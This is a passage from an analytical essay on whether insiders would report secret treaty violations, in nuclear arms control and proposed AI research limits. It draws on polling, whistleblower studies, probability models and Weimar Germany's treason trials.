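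The Model Convention's immunity doesn't solve this problem, because it protects a person from prosecution for making a report but not for his part in the violation. The drafters therefore added a provision for people who voluntarily confess before the Agency has heard about the violation from anyone else. The Agency may exempt them from punishment, depending on how grave the violation was and whether its consequences can still be prevented or reversed.

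This gives participants a reason to hurry, because each knows that a colleague's report could end his own chance of an exemption. But he can't be sure of being first, because under another clause, which not all the drafters accepted, the Agency would keep reports confidential until it brought formal charges. The engineer might confess and learn only afterwards that someone else had already reported. Even if he was first, the Agency could still refuse him the exemption. A guaranteed exemption for junior staff would be a better offer, and it would make it harder for the programme's leaders to trust their subordinates.

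A duty to report is also in tension with the right to a fair trial. Under the Model Convention, accused persons have the rights set out in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including the right not to be compelled to confess guilt. A court might well refuse to punish a participant in a violation for failing to report himself. The duty would then be easier to enforce against bystanders than against the participants, who knew the most.

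Because Article X only protects voluntary reports, a participant can lawfully stay silent. If he does report, he may still be punished, because MIRI's draft also requires governments to penalise researchers who do forbidden research. Article X bans criminal action in retaliation for a report, but it doesn't settle whether a government may prosecute a whistleblower for the research he has described. A vindictive government could do so and claim it was only carrying out the treaty.

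### Reporting to be on the safe side

A penalty for silence may also produce too many reports. Suppose an engineer thinks he has seen a real violation with probability *p*. The trouble and risk of reporting it amount to *C*. If the violation is real, stopping it is worth *B* to him, and he expects a punishment of *S* if he says nothing. He will report if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *S*), so a larger *S* leads him to report violations he thinks are less likely to be real.

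In a country where reporting is fairly safe, with *C* = 1 and *B* = 2, a citizen who faces no penalty for silence reports if he is more than 50 per cent sure. With a penalty of *S* = 8, he reports if he is more than 10 per cent sure. In a country where reporting is dangerous, with *C* = 20, the same penalty won't make him report even a violation he is certain about, because 2 + 8 is less than 20. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same penalty could bring the inspectorate many more doubtful reports from safe countries without adding any from dangerous ones.

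Vague or changing rules would make this worse. The Model Convention defines nuclear weapons research partly by its purpose, which a colleague can only guess. Under MIRI's draft, the agency's head could change the boundaries of restricted AI research immediately in an emergency, and the change could stand for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. A researcher who could be punished for not reporting would have good reason to report anything near the boundary.

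Child-abuse laws offer a way to test a universal duty to report outside arms control. Some American states require every adult to report suspected abuse, while others require it only of certain professions, such as teachers and doctors. If a universal duty uncovers abuse that would otherwise stay hidden, investigators should confirm more cases in states where everyone must report. If it mainly leads people to report to protect themselves, investigators in those states should receive more reports but confirm a smaller share.

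Evidence that the universal laws work would only weakly support a treaty duty, because the police and courts support an adult who reports a neighbour for child abuse but may act against a citizen who reports a secret weapons programme. The comparison is more useful for deciding whom a treaty should cover. If the extra reports from the general public were mostly unfounded, drafters could limit the duty to people in relevant jobs, such as weapons engineers and laboratory managers, and give everyone else a protected right to report.

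## Whether people would report their own government

The belief that enough citizens would report a violation rests largely on one opinion poll. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, designed it for Melman's 1958 study, and Rotblat was still relying on it 35 years later. The poll found wide support for citizen reporting, but its respondents faced an easier question than a weapons engineer would face under a treaty.

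### What people said in March 1958

George Gallup's polling institute and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries between 7 and 13 March 1958, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* ran the poll in Japan later that month. Together they questioned 3,629 people. Evan wanted to know three things:

1. Would people favour a world-wide organisation whose regular inspections made sure that no country, the United States and Russia included, was making nuclear bombs or missiles?
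2. If it existed, would they favour "making it each person's duty to report any attempt" to make such weapons in secret?
3. "If you, yourself, knew that someone in" the respondent's own country was "attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons", would you report it to the organisation's local office?

The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| Country | People interviewed | For the inspectorate | For a duty to report | Would report personally | Yes to all three |
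|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

Evan expected support to fall from each question to the next, because each asked for a greater sacrifice. Support did fall in four countries, but it rose in the United States. Americans who opposed the inspectorate often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who promised to report talked mostly about obeying the law. By subtraction, 24 per cent of Americans said they would report a violation even though they had withheld approval from the inspectorate, the duty or both. They seem to have meant that they would do whatever the law required, and were probably not expressing the loyalty to mankind that Rotblat hoped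 for.

The samples were small, with 200 to 290 interviews per country, so the margin of error is at least five or six percentage points. In India the pollsters drew names from electoral registers, which listed few women, and in Japan 43 per cent of respondents were college graduates. Rotblat nevertheless wrote that the samples matched the populations by age and sex. He also reported no difference between men and women, which is roughly true for the six countries combined. But in India 69 per cent of men and only 44 per cent of women said they would report a violation, while in Japan women were more willing than men.

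In every country, the people who worried most about nuclear war were also the most willing to report. Over half the manual workers in the Japanese sample were fishermen, whom Evan thought especially aware of radioactive fallout, and 92 per cent of the group said they would report. A successful treaty could therefore make people less willing to report, because those who no longer fear a nuclear war may lose interest in preventing one. Fear may also discourage reporting. Melman thought a government might cheat because it was convinced that the country was unsafe without the weapons, and citizens who agreed might want it to have them.

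### What the third question left out

Portnoy thought the questionnaire was poorly designed. The third question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and he couldn't tell how many people took that to include their own government. A respondent might have pictured a criminal gang or a group of foreign agents, whom most people would report without feeling disloyal. The question also made reporting look easy, because the respondent already knew about the violation, had an office to report it to, and was not told of any risk of losing a job or going to prison.

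Evan himself tried to find out what the questions measured by putting them to 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. Among the scientists, 97 per cent favoured inspection, compared with 53 per cent of the Legionnaires. The gap was smaller on personal reporting, which 84 per cent of the scientists and 59 per cent of the Legionnaires said they would do.

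Legionnaires were more willing than the British public to say yes to the third question. One would expect far fewer of them to say yes if people had understood it as a choice between their country and the world. Evan concluded that people faced with an unfamiliar proposal may have fallen back on familiar ideas such as peace or legal duty. The two groups were small and came from New York City branches, so their answers are weak evidence about either organisation as a whole, but they support Portnoy's suspicion about the question.

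A Norwegian survey from 1964 agrees with Evan's poll. The peace researcher Johan Galtung studied his country's views on disarmament in *Attitudes towards different forms of disarmament* (Galtung, 1966). Portnoy cites him for the finding that an "overwhelming percentage" of Norwegians favoured inspection by the people and would take part, but gives no figures. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so a Norwegian could promise to report a secret bomb factory without seriously expecting his own government to run one. Four of Evan's six countries also had no nuclear weapons in March 1958.

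Nobody polled Soviet citizens, and Melman thought their answers would have been far harder to interpret than Western ones, because polling relies on people being able to express their political opinions safely. Portnoy saw no reason to think Soviet scientists would be less willing than others, and pointed to the country's tradition of ordinary people helping to enforce the law. But Soviet volunteer patrols and neighbourhood courts helped the state control its citizens, so taking part in them isn't good evidence that people would expose the state to a foreign organisation.

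### The 51 scientists and engineers

Across the six countries, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of everybody else. Rotblat called the difference significant and concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizen reporting. Evan thought they might be more willing because they understood how destructive the weapons were and were used to communicating across borders.

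There were only 51 of them, so 84 per cent means 43 people. If they had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably consistent with the result) would run from about 72 to 92 per cent. The figure for everybody else is just below that range, so the difference probably isn't due to chance alone.

The gap between scientists and the general public may still have little to do with science. Britain was the least willing country and supplied over a quarter of all the interviews, which pulled down the figure for the general public. Outside Britain, about 76 per cent of all respondents said they would report, which is within the range for scientists. Evan pooled the 51 scientists without saying how many came from each country, but if few were British, much of the gap could come from nationality. Class could also explain some of it, since 83 per cent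 of non-manual workers in the American sample said they would report.

Even a reliable figure for scientists in general wouldn't apply to a secret programme, because the government chooses who works there. Portnoy quotes an earlier writer who thought idealistic researchers would be weak links in any secret project unless the government frightened them or selected people for fanatical patriotism. That writer also doubted that fanatics were often the most creative scientists. A government that hires for loyalty may therefore make slower progress, which helps the other parties, but its staff will also be much less willing to report than any poll suggests.

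### From saying to doing

Evan wasn't confident that the answers predicted what people would do. People are more likely to act on an opinion if they hold it strongly and think it important, and few of his respondents can have had a settled view about an organisation that didn't exist. He had money for only four opinion questions, so he couldn't measure how strongly respondents felt.

Melman saw some grounds for optimism, because a treaty would make reporting lawful and social scientists had found that public opinion tends to move in favour of a law after it passes. He thought support might even grow, provided that governments didn't try to undermine the agreement. But verification is needed mainly when a government does try to undermine it. He also had no evidence that even half of those who said yes would act.

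Past whistleblower cases show what reporting can involve. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) picked 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Nearly three-quarters are American. Where the evidence was incomplete, Beri and Baker gave a range whose lower end counts only the cases they could confirm.

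At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. Many had other motives too. At least a third bore a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive. At least 90 per cent were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives, and between 20 and 33 per cent had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, including dismissal, harassment and, in at least four cases, death threats. The main potential deterrents were fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on what they said.

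Only four of the 30, or 13 per cent, sought anonymity. Beri and Baker think this is partly because a story with a named hero is more likely to become famous. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost their anonymity. Both had leaked American government secrets, so their position was closer to a treaty informant's than that of most of the others.

The study can't show how likely people are to report. A reporting rate is the number of people who report divided by the number who know, and this sample contains only people who reported, succeeded and became well known. If each of the 30 had ten colleagues who knew just as much and kept quiet, the reporting rate would be one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If each had a thousand silent colleagues, it would be 0.1 per cent, and the 30 cases would look the same. Wrongdoing that nobody reported doesn't appear in the sample. Beri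 and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too patchy to publish. The rate matters because the chance that at least one person reports a secret programme depends on it.

The figure for retaliation could be too high, because harsh treatment may make a case famous and so more likely to be listed. It could also be too low, because the list leaves out anyone whose employer frightened them into silence at the first complaint.

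In at least two-thirds of the 30 cases, the whistleblower first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Yet in the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. Even successful whistleblowing would often have been too slow to stop Melman's two-year missile programme.

### Whether rewards help

Later evidence supports Szilard's view that people respond to money, but it doesn't settle Rotblat's worry about false reports. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards made people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether payment weakens moral motives. Few of the 30 whistleblowers had a financial motive, but this may be because rewards were rarely offered. Only four had used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

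The best-known reward programme belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. If a tip leads to a penalty, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 per cent of it. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. That doesn't mean most of the other tips were false, because investigations take years and a true tip may not lead to a penalty. It's also unclear how many tips would have arrived without the rewards. But an inspectorate that offered money would have to be ready to sort through many tips, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is too small for this work.

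Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. A company loses its reason to obey the law only if it expects punishment whether it obeys or not. This argument holds fairly well for a financial regulator, which can quietly drop a bad tip. An arms inspectorate might have to ask for access to a military site to check a report, and the request could cause a dispute even if inspectors found nothing.

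Paying only for confirmed violations would remove most of the profit from lying. Szilard had already thought of something similar, according to Rotblat. He wanted the accused government to pay the $1 million reward and get it back if the information turned out to be wrong. This wouldn't stop a government from sending false reports to overwhelm the inspectorate, since its motive wouldn't be money.

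A treaty body would also need a source of funds. The SEC programme ties its awards to the penalties that result from tips, but a state caught breaking a treaty may never pay a fine. The economic work that Beri and Baker cite suggests that rewards should rise with what the violator gains and what the whistleblower loses, so the sums could be large. Someone who reports a secret weapons programme may lose a career, a home and a country. Paying only expenses, as Rotblat preferred, would not cover most of this loss. A payment large enough to let the whistleblower start again abroad would be closer to compensation than to a bribe.

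### What AI company staff have said

There seems to be no equivalent of Evan's poll for AI researchers yet. The closest is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who want to raise concerns from inside AI companies. AIWI developed it with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and the channels for doing so, and AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey checks that they are insiders with questions about trivial details that only insiders would know. Respondents will probably be more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues, so their answers could show what discourages such people from reporting, but not what share of all staff would report.

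AIWI's *AI Companies* reports some findings from earlier interviews and an anonymous survey. A large share of the insiders interviewed didn't know about or understand their employer's internal whistleblowing system. Some AI employees suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size and was campaigning at the time for the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so this is evidence that some staff distrust the channels, but not of how many do.

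Company managers are easier to question than their employees. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, but it went to the companies rather than their staff. The answers can show which channels a company says it has, but not whether employees would dare to use them. Asking employees directly can draw objections from the company. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says it received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company after a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblower channels.

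AI staff have a lot to lose by reporting. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Existing whistleblower laws don't explicitly mention equity, which is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year to these engineers. Foreign employees in the United States may also lose their visas if they lose their jobs. Ganz and Koch still think the main deterrent is the belief that nobody will act on a report. They have no survey of AI staff to support that ranking, but doubt about whether anyone would act was also common among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers.

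Many employees first try to solve a problem inside the company. AIWI studied six publicly named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, and all of them had done so. Like Beri and Baker's sample, this one includes only known cases and has the same bias. Complaining internally first would be dangerous under a treaty if the company's leaders had ordered the violation, because a researcher who complained to them would identify himself before the inspectorate had heard about it.

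Employees do speak out together. More than 1,300 signed a July letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research (Fortune, 2026). But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive had also signed.

A useful poll of AI researchers would have to describe a harder case than Evan did. Respondents would imagine that their employer was doing the forbidden research with the government's approval, that they were fairly sure of this but not certain, and that their colleagues could guess who had reported it. Pollsters should also ask whether respondents had ever known of a serious breach of the rules at work, and what they did about it. The answers would depend on people's honesty and memory, but the poll would include people who knew and said nothing, whom a list of famous whistleblowers leaves out.

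## The chance that at least one person reports

Societal verification can work even if almost all insiders keep quiet, because only one of them has to report a violation. Melman relied on this when he argued that a single defector could reveal a secret missile programme. But the argument rests on assumptions that a government can do a lot to undermine.

### The argument from numbers as a formula

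Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each has the same probability *p* of reporting it, whatever the others do. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If people decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p* for treaty violations, so the values here are assumed:

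- With 5,000 people and *p* = 0.001, the chance is about 99 per cent.
- With 50 people and *p* = 0.001, it is about 5 per cent.
- With 50 people and *p* = 0.01, it is about 39 per cent.

A *p* of 0.001 means that only one insider in a thousand would report. Even then, about 700 insiders are enough for an even chance of at least one report, and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Half the British respondents in Evan's poll said they would report. If insiders actually reported at that rate, seven of them would be enough for a 99 per cent chance.

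### Shared loyalty

The formula assumes that each person's decision is independent of the others. But the staff of a secret programme are chosen by the same criteria, hear the same propaganda and fear the same police. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the government has picked a group in which nobody will ever talk, and a 50 per cent chance that it has picked an ordinary group with *p* = 0.001. Then the chance of a report from 5,000 people is only about 50 per cent. It would still be about 50 per cent with 50,000 people, because extra people help only if the group is ordinary.

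An average reporting rate would hide this problem. In the example, the average person reports with probability 0.0005. Putting that average into the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one report from 5,000 people, when the true figure is 50 per cent. For 50 people, both calculations give about 2.5 per cent. Shared loyalty therefore distorts the estimate most for large programmes, where the argument from numbers looks strongest.

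Melman recognised that whole groups might stay silent, either because they shared an ideology or because their government used terror so routinely that even people who resented the programme wouldn't talk. Portnoy quotes Ithiel de Sola Pool, who thought inspection was unlikely to succeed against a population united in deceiving the inspectors, much as an army struggles against guerrillas whom the people hide. Still, finding 5,000 reliable welders, chemists and accountants is harder than finding 50 reliable scientists, so a 50 per cent chance of complete silence is probably too high an estimate for a large programme that recruits from the ordinary workforce.

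### Counting only those who understand

*n* is the number of people who know that they are looking at a violation, which may be far smaller than the number employed. If only one in a hundred of a programme's 5,000 staff understands its purpose, *n* is 50, and the chance of a report at *p* = 0.001 falls from 99 to 5 per cent. Keeping the other 4,950 ignorant reduces the chance about as much as making all 5,000 a hundred times less likely to report. An inspectorate can raise *n* by teaching workers to recognise forbidden components, without changing anybody's loyalty.

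Insiders may also tell their families and friends, but this raises the chance of a report less than it seems to. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that a secret told to a spouse may go no further, or may spread only as a rumour that outsiders have no reason to believe.

### Waiting for somebody else

People who want a violation exposed may still keep quiet if they expect a colleague to take the risk. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this problem the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) sets out the standard version, in which everyone gains 1 if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses *c*, an amount between 0 and 1. A person alone will volunteer, because 1 − *c* is greater than 0, but each person in a group would rather leave it to the others.

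Suppose everyone volunteers with the same probability *v*. A volunteer gets 1 − *c*. A person who holds back gets 1 if any of the other *n* − 1 people volunteers, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)^(*n* − 1). People will leave their choice to chance only if both options have the same expected payoff, so (1 − *v*)^(*n* − 1) must equal *c*. The probability that all *n* people stay silent is then *c*^(*n*/(*n* − 1)), which rises towards *c* as the group grows.

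Reporting one's own government is dangerous, so take *c* = 0.8. A lone insider would certainly report. With two insiders the chance of at least one report is 36 per cent, with five it is 24 per cent, and with 50 it is just over 20 per cent. As the group grows, each person's willingness to report falls fast enough to more than offset the extra people.

Experiments support only part of this theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But according to Guha, once groups passed a certain size, the chance that nobody volunteered fell instead of rising. Guha also cites an experiment by Healy and Pate with a cost equivalent to *c* = 0.25. People volunteered 51 per cent of the time in pairs and 26 per cent of the time in groups of six. If they chose independently, at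 least one person would volunteer in 76 per cent of pairs and 83 per cent of the larger groups. The theory predicts a fall from 94 to 81 per cent.

Guha explains this by saying that some people always volunteer because they plan for the worst case, in which nobody else acts. This may not carry over to treaty violations, because a volunteer in the game always succeeds, whereas an inspectorate might ignore an insider's report. The worst result of reporting would then be to suffer for it and achieve nothing, which is worse than keeping quiet. Cautious people who would volunteer in a laboratory game might therefore keep quiet in a weapons plant.

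Waiting for someone else to report can also delay the report. In a model by Campos-Mercade that Guha describes, larger groups are more likely to help eventually, but each member takes longer to act. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention's possible exemption for participants who confess first would discourage this delay.

### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* from real cases had nothing to do with arms control. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon come out. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

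| Secret | Staff counted | Years to exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes's model adds time to the basic formula. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, he puts the expected rate of exposure at *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* per year. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*φt*). To estimate *p*, he assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out.

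The next table applies his lowest and highest rates to groups of different sizes.

| People in the group | Low rate, 2 years | Low rate, 10 years | High rate, 2 years | High rate, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 2% | 21% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 18% | 76% | Over 99% |

Grimes used the low rate to favour the conspirators, and still found that hoaxes needing hundreds of thousands of people would be exposed within about four years. An arms inspectorate faces much smaller groups, for which the low rate implies little chance of exposure. By Grimes's figures, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with only a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Melman's smallest secret missile force would employ 20,000 people for two years, and the chance that any of them would expose it is still only about 15 per cent.

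Three days after the paper appeared, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had put a changing rate into an equation that works only for a constant one. For groups that shrink as their members die, his curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, even though the chance that a secret has already come out cannot fall over time. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the equation with one that adds up the changing rate over time. The figures in the table above are unaffected, because they assume groups of constant size.

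### Why the estimates differ so widely

Grimes's highest rate is 60 times his lowest, and much of that gap may come from how he counted people. He couldn't tell how many NSA staff knew about PRISM, so he counted all of them, which makes his lowest figure a rate per employee. If only 300 knew, the rate among them would be a hundred times higher. Applying the per-employee rate only to the people who understand a programme would adjust twice for those who don't, and make exposure look far too unlikely.

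Other problems make the estimates too high. Hagen objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that had come out, which is also a weakness of Beri and Baker's study. Grimes accepted that this might bias his rates upwards but thought his generous staff numbers more than made up for it, a claim that cannot be checked. His 50 per cent assumption is a guess, because a secret with only a 10 per cent chance of exposure will sometimes come out. If PRISM's chance was 10 per cent, the rate would be about a seventh of his figure.

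The answer also depends on what counts as a leak. Grimes assumed that any leak would end the secret, but Hagen notes that several people had revealed NSA surveillance before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, spoke out in 2006, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in medical journals. If only one report in ten convinces the inspectorate, the chance of exposure with 5,000 people and *p* = 0.001 drops from 99 to 39 per cent. But none of these whistleblowers had an international inspectorate whose job was to follow up their reports, and some might have needed less proof with one.

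Three such different cases can't supply a general value of *p*. Another commenter on the paper made this objection, and the paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but all three secrets belonged to American agencies, and none involved a treaty that required people to report. The rate for a secret weapons programme could be higher if the law protects informants, or lower if the government threatens their families.

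The rate may also change over the life of a programme. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later application of the model, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that someone who has kept quiet for nine years is as likely to talk in the tenth as a newcomer is in the first. But most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers spoke up within a year. If that is typical, most people who report do so early, and a programme that has kept its secret for several years with the same staff is less likely to be reported than the model implies.

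### What chance of exposure would deter a government

A government has to decide whether to cheat before it knows whether it will be exposed. Suppose it would gain *G* if the cheating stayed secret and lose *L* if it were exposed, and the chance of exposure is *d*. On average, the government gains from cheating if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, or equivalently, if *d* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*).

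If exposure would do a government as much harm as successful cheating would do it good, the chance of exposure has to reach 50 per cent before cheating stops being worthwhile. If the harm would be four times the benefit, 20 per cent is enough. At the 18 per cent that Grimes's low rate gives for 5,000 people over ten years, the harm would have to be about four and a half times the benefit. A modest chance of a report could therefore deter a government that has a lot to lose from sanctions or a new arms race, but probably not one that believes its survival depends on the weapon.

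This calculation assumes that exposure comes in time to stop the programme. Suppose that a finished weapon is worth 10 to the government. If the programme is exposed before completion, it ends and the government loses 20. If it is exposed afterwards, the government keeps the weapon and loses only 5, because other countries are more careful with a state that is already armed. If there is a 50 per cent chance of exposure before completion and none afterwards, cheating is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, and the government is better off complying. If the 50 per cent chance comes only after completion, cheating is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. The inspectorate is equally likely to catch the violation in both cases, but it deters the government only in the first.

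Portnoy notes that early discovery also gives other countries more freedom in designing sanctions, and that it's easier to talk a government out of a weapon before it has spent billions on it. But the fewest people usually know about a programme at the start, when it consists of a research group. By the time thousands of production workers could report it, the weapon may be nearly ready.

Using fewer people for longer wouldn't by itself help a government hide a programme. In Grimes's model, 4,000 people working for ten years are about as likely to expose a programme as 20,000 working for two. Other countries would also have eight more years in which a report would come early enough for them to act. The government benefits only if it can make the smaller group more loyal or keep a larger share of its members ignorant.

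The government also knows more about its staff than other countries do. In the earlier example of shared loyalty, outsiders would estimate a 50 per cent chance of exposure, because they can't tell whether the government has picked a silent group or an ordinary one. A government that can tell will cheat only if its staff are loyal, so most of the programmes that go ahead would be ones that nobody reports.

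## Secret weapons programmes that citizens did and did not report

Germany in the 1920s is the nearest thing to a real test of citizen reporting. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force and paramilitary organisations. Allied inspectors worked in the country until January 1927, and the press was free enough to criticise the army. The army broke the treaty throughout this period. Many Germans found out about the violations, and some disclosed them, which the courts treated as treason.

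### What Germans knew and whom they told

Emil Gumbel, a statistician and pacifist who had helped to expose Germany's secret rearmament, later wrote a chapter for Melman's 1958 study. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018), which appears to reprint the chapter's opening, lists three conditions that made the evasion possible. The first was popular backing, as Germans widely resented restrictions that applied only to them and inflation had impoverished them. The others were a group of soldiers and nationalists dedicated to evading the treaty, and adequate methods of hiding the work.

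*The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (Bergien, 2008) describes wide support for the secret preparations at national and local level, and civil servants who also helped by collaborating with the army. Even the Social Democrats, whose newspaper exposed some of the violations, were half-hearted critics. According to *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026), the Social Democrat Paul Levi told a court in 1928 that nobody in the party's parliamentary group seriously opposed the rearmament.

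The inspectors found some weapons themselves. The Auckland Star's *Hidden Guns* (1920) reported that in April 1920 they seized barges loaded with ammunition at Stettin, a Baltic port. It took a leak to expose the Ministry of Defence's role. A socialist newspaper then revealed that General Hans von Seeckt had told the cabinet that the ministry had known about the transport and approved it.

Workers with first-hand knowledge didn't always help. At a factory in Saxony in 1922, inspectors found a doorway bricked up so recently that the mortar was still wet. The workmen backed the management in refusing to open it, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. At Stettin, dockers who had seen Russian ships deliver shells for the German army accepted extra pay to keep it secret. The Social Democrats still learned of the deliveries in December 1926, shortly after their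 newspaper *Vorwärts* had exposed the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, according to an account on the blog Far Outliers (2024). A week after the newspaper report, the party's Philipp Scheidemann raised the matter in parliament, where he had immunity.

The inspectors may have paid for information as well. *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, an amateur history page that draws on Gumbel's chapter, mentions cash bounties for tips about hidden arms, but not how many people claimed them. It also describes assaults on the inspectors, whose legal status in Germany was never fully settled, so they could not have protected an informant.

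Informants sometimes needed protection from violence. In October 1920 Maria Sandmayr, a young housemaid in Bavaria, tried to report weapons she had seen at a former employer's country house. She mistook the printer's address on a poster about surrendering arms for that of the authorities, so she told the wrong people. Soon afterwards somebody strangled her and left a note accusing her of betraying her country. Nationalist groups killed several other suspected informants over the next few years.

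### The treason trials

Germans who published what they knew could be prosecuted under a treason clause left over from the empire, which covered anyone who disclosed news that had to be kept from other governments for the "good of the Reich". In 1922 the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, wanted to apply it narrowly. He argued that revealing an arms dump did little harm if the government was honestly trying to disarm, but that prosecuting the person who revealed it would suggest the government wanted it hidden. That October, a Bavarian special court nevertheless sentenced the journalist Felix Fechenbach to five years for passing information about paramilitary groups to the foreign press and a news agency. The Bavarian government later pardoned him.

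In 1923, after French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, the supreme court sentenced another journalist, Walter Oehme, to a year in prison for reports about paramilitary recruitment and secret talks on border defence. The judges held that the Treaty of Versailles bound only states, so a citizen couldn't rely on it, and that for every citizen "the good of his own state is his highest commandment". Clark, Sohn and Rotblat later proposed reporting clauses meant to reverse this rule.

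Whether a report was true made little difference to the court. It thought Oehme's reports were false, but this affected only his sentence. In 1928 it convicted Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob over articles about a ferry accident in which eighty soldiers had drowned. Jacob had claimed that many of the dead were temporary volunteers whom the army was training illegally. The judges found this untrue but still sentenced both men to nine months, because even a false report could give the Allies material to use against Germany. They also criticised the men for not going to the authorities first. The defence replied that the Defence Ministry never responded to such complaints, and Tscheu found ministry records in which a later minister admitted that it had been unclear where to send complaints of this kind.

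The most famous trial arose from a March 1929 article by the aircraft designer Walter Kreiser in *Die Weltbühne*, a weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky. Kreiser accused the army of secretly developing an air force and working with the Soviet Red Army. In November 1931 the supreme court sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison. Kreiser fled to France, where he published accounts of the closed trial. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released in December under an amnesty. After the Nazis took power, the secret police arrested and tortured him and sent him to a concentration camp, as German History in Documents and Images' *Carl von Ossietzky as Prisoner in a Concentration Camp* records. He received the Nobel Peace Prize while still a prisoner and died in 1938.

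His conviction still stands. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen the case in 1992. Its decision, published in the law journal HRR-Strafrecht, explains that, with rare exceptions, a court can retry a case only if the original judges got the facts wrong, not just the law.

The supreme court convicted only eleven journalists of treason during the republic, most of them with links to the communist movement. Their sentences averaged eighteen months in a fortress, a mild form of custody in which they could go on publishing, and amnesties often shortened them. Jacob said before his trial that he and his supporters weren't worried. But the law allowed up to fifteen years in a harsh prison, and Tscheu notes that people convicted of other kinds of treason received much heavier sentences than journalists did. A docker who went straight to the inspectors therefore probably ran a greater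 legal risk than an editor who published.

### What the exposures achieved

The Allied governments learned little from the press because by the mid-1920s they already knew of most of the violations, some of which they tolerated. Tucholsky used this to defend his fellow editor in *Für Carl v. Ossietzky*, arguing that Kreiser's facts were true but that nobody had betrayed anything, since the French already knew them.

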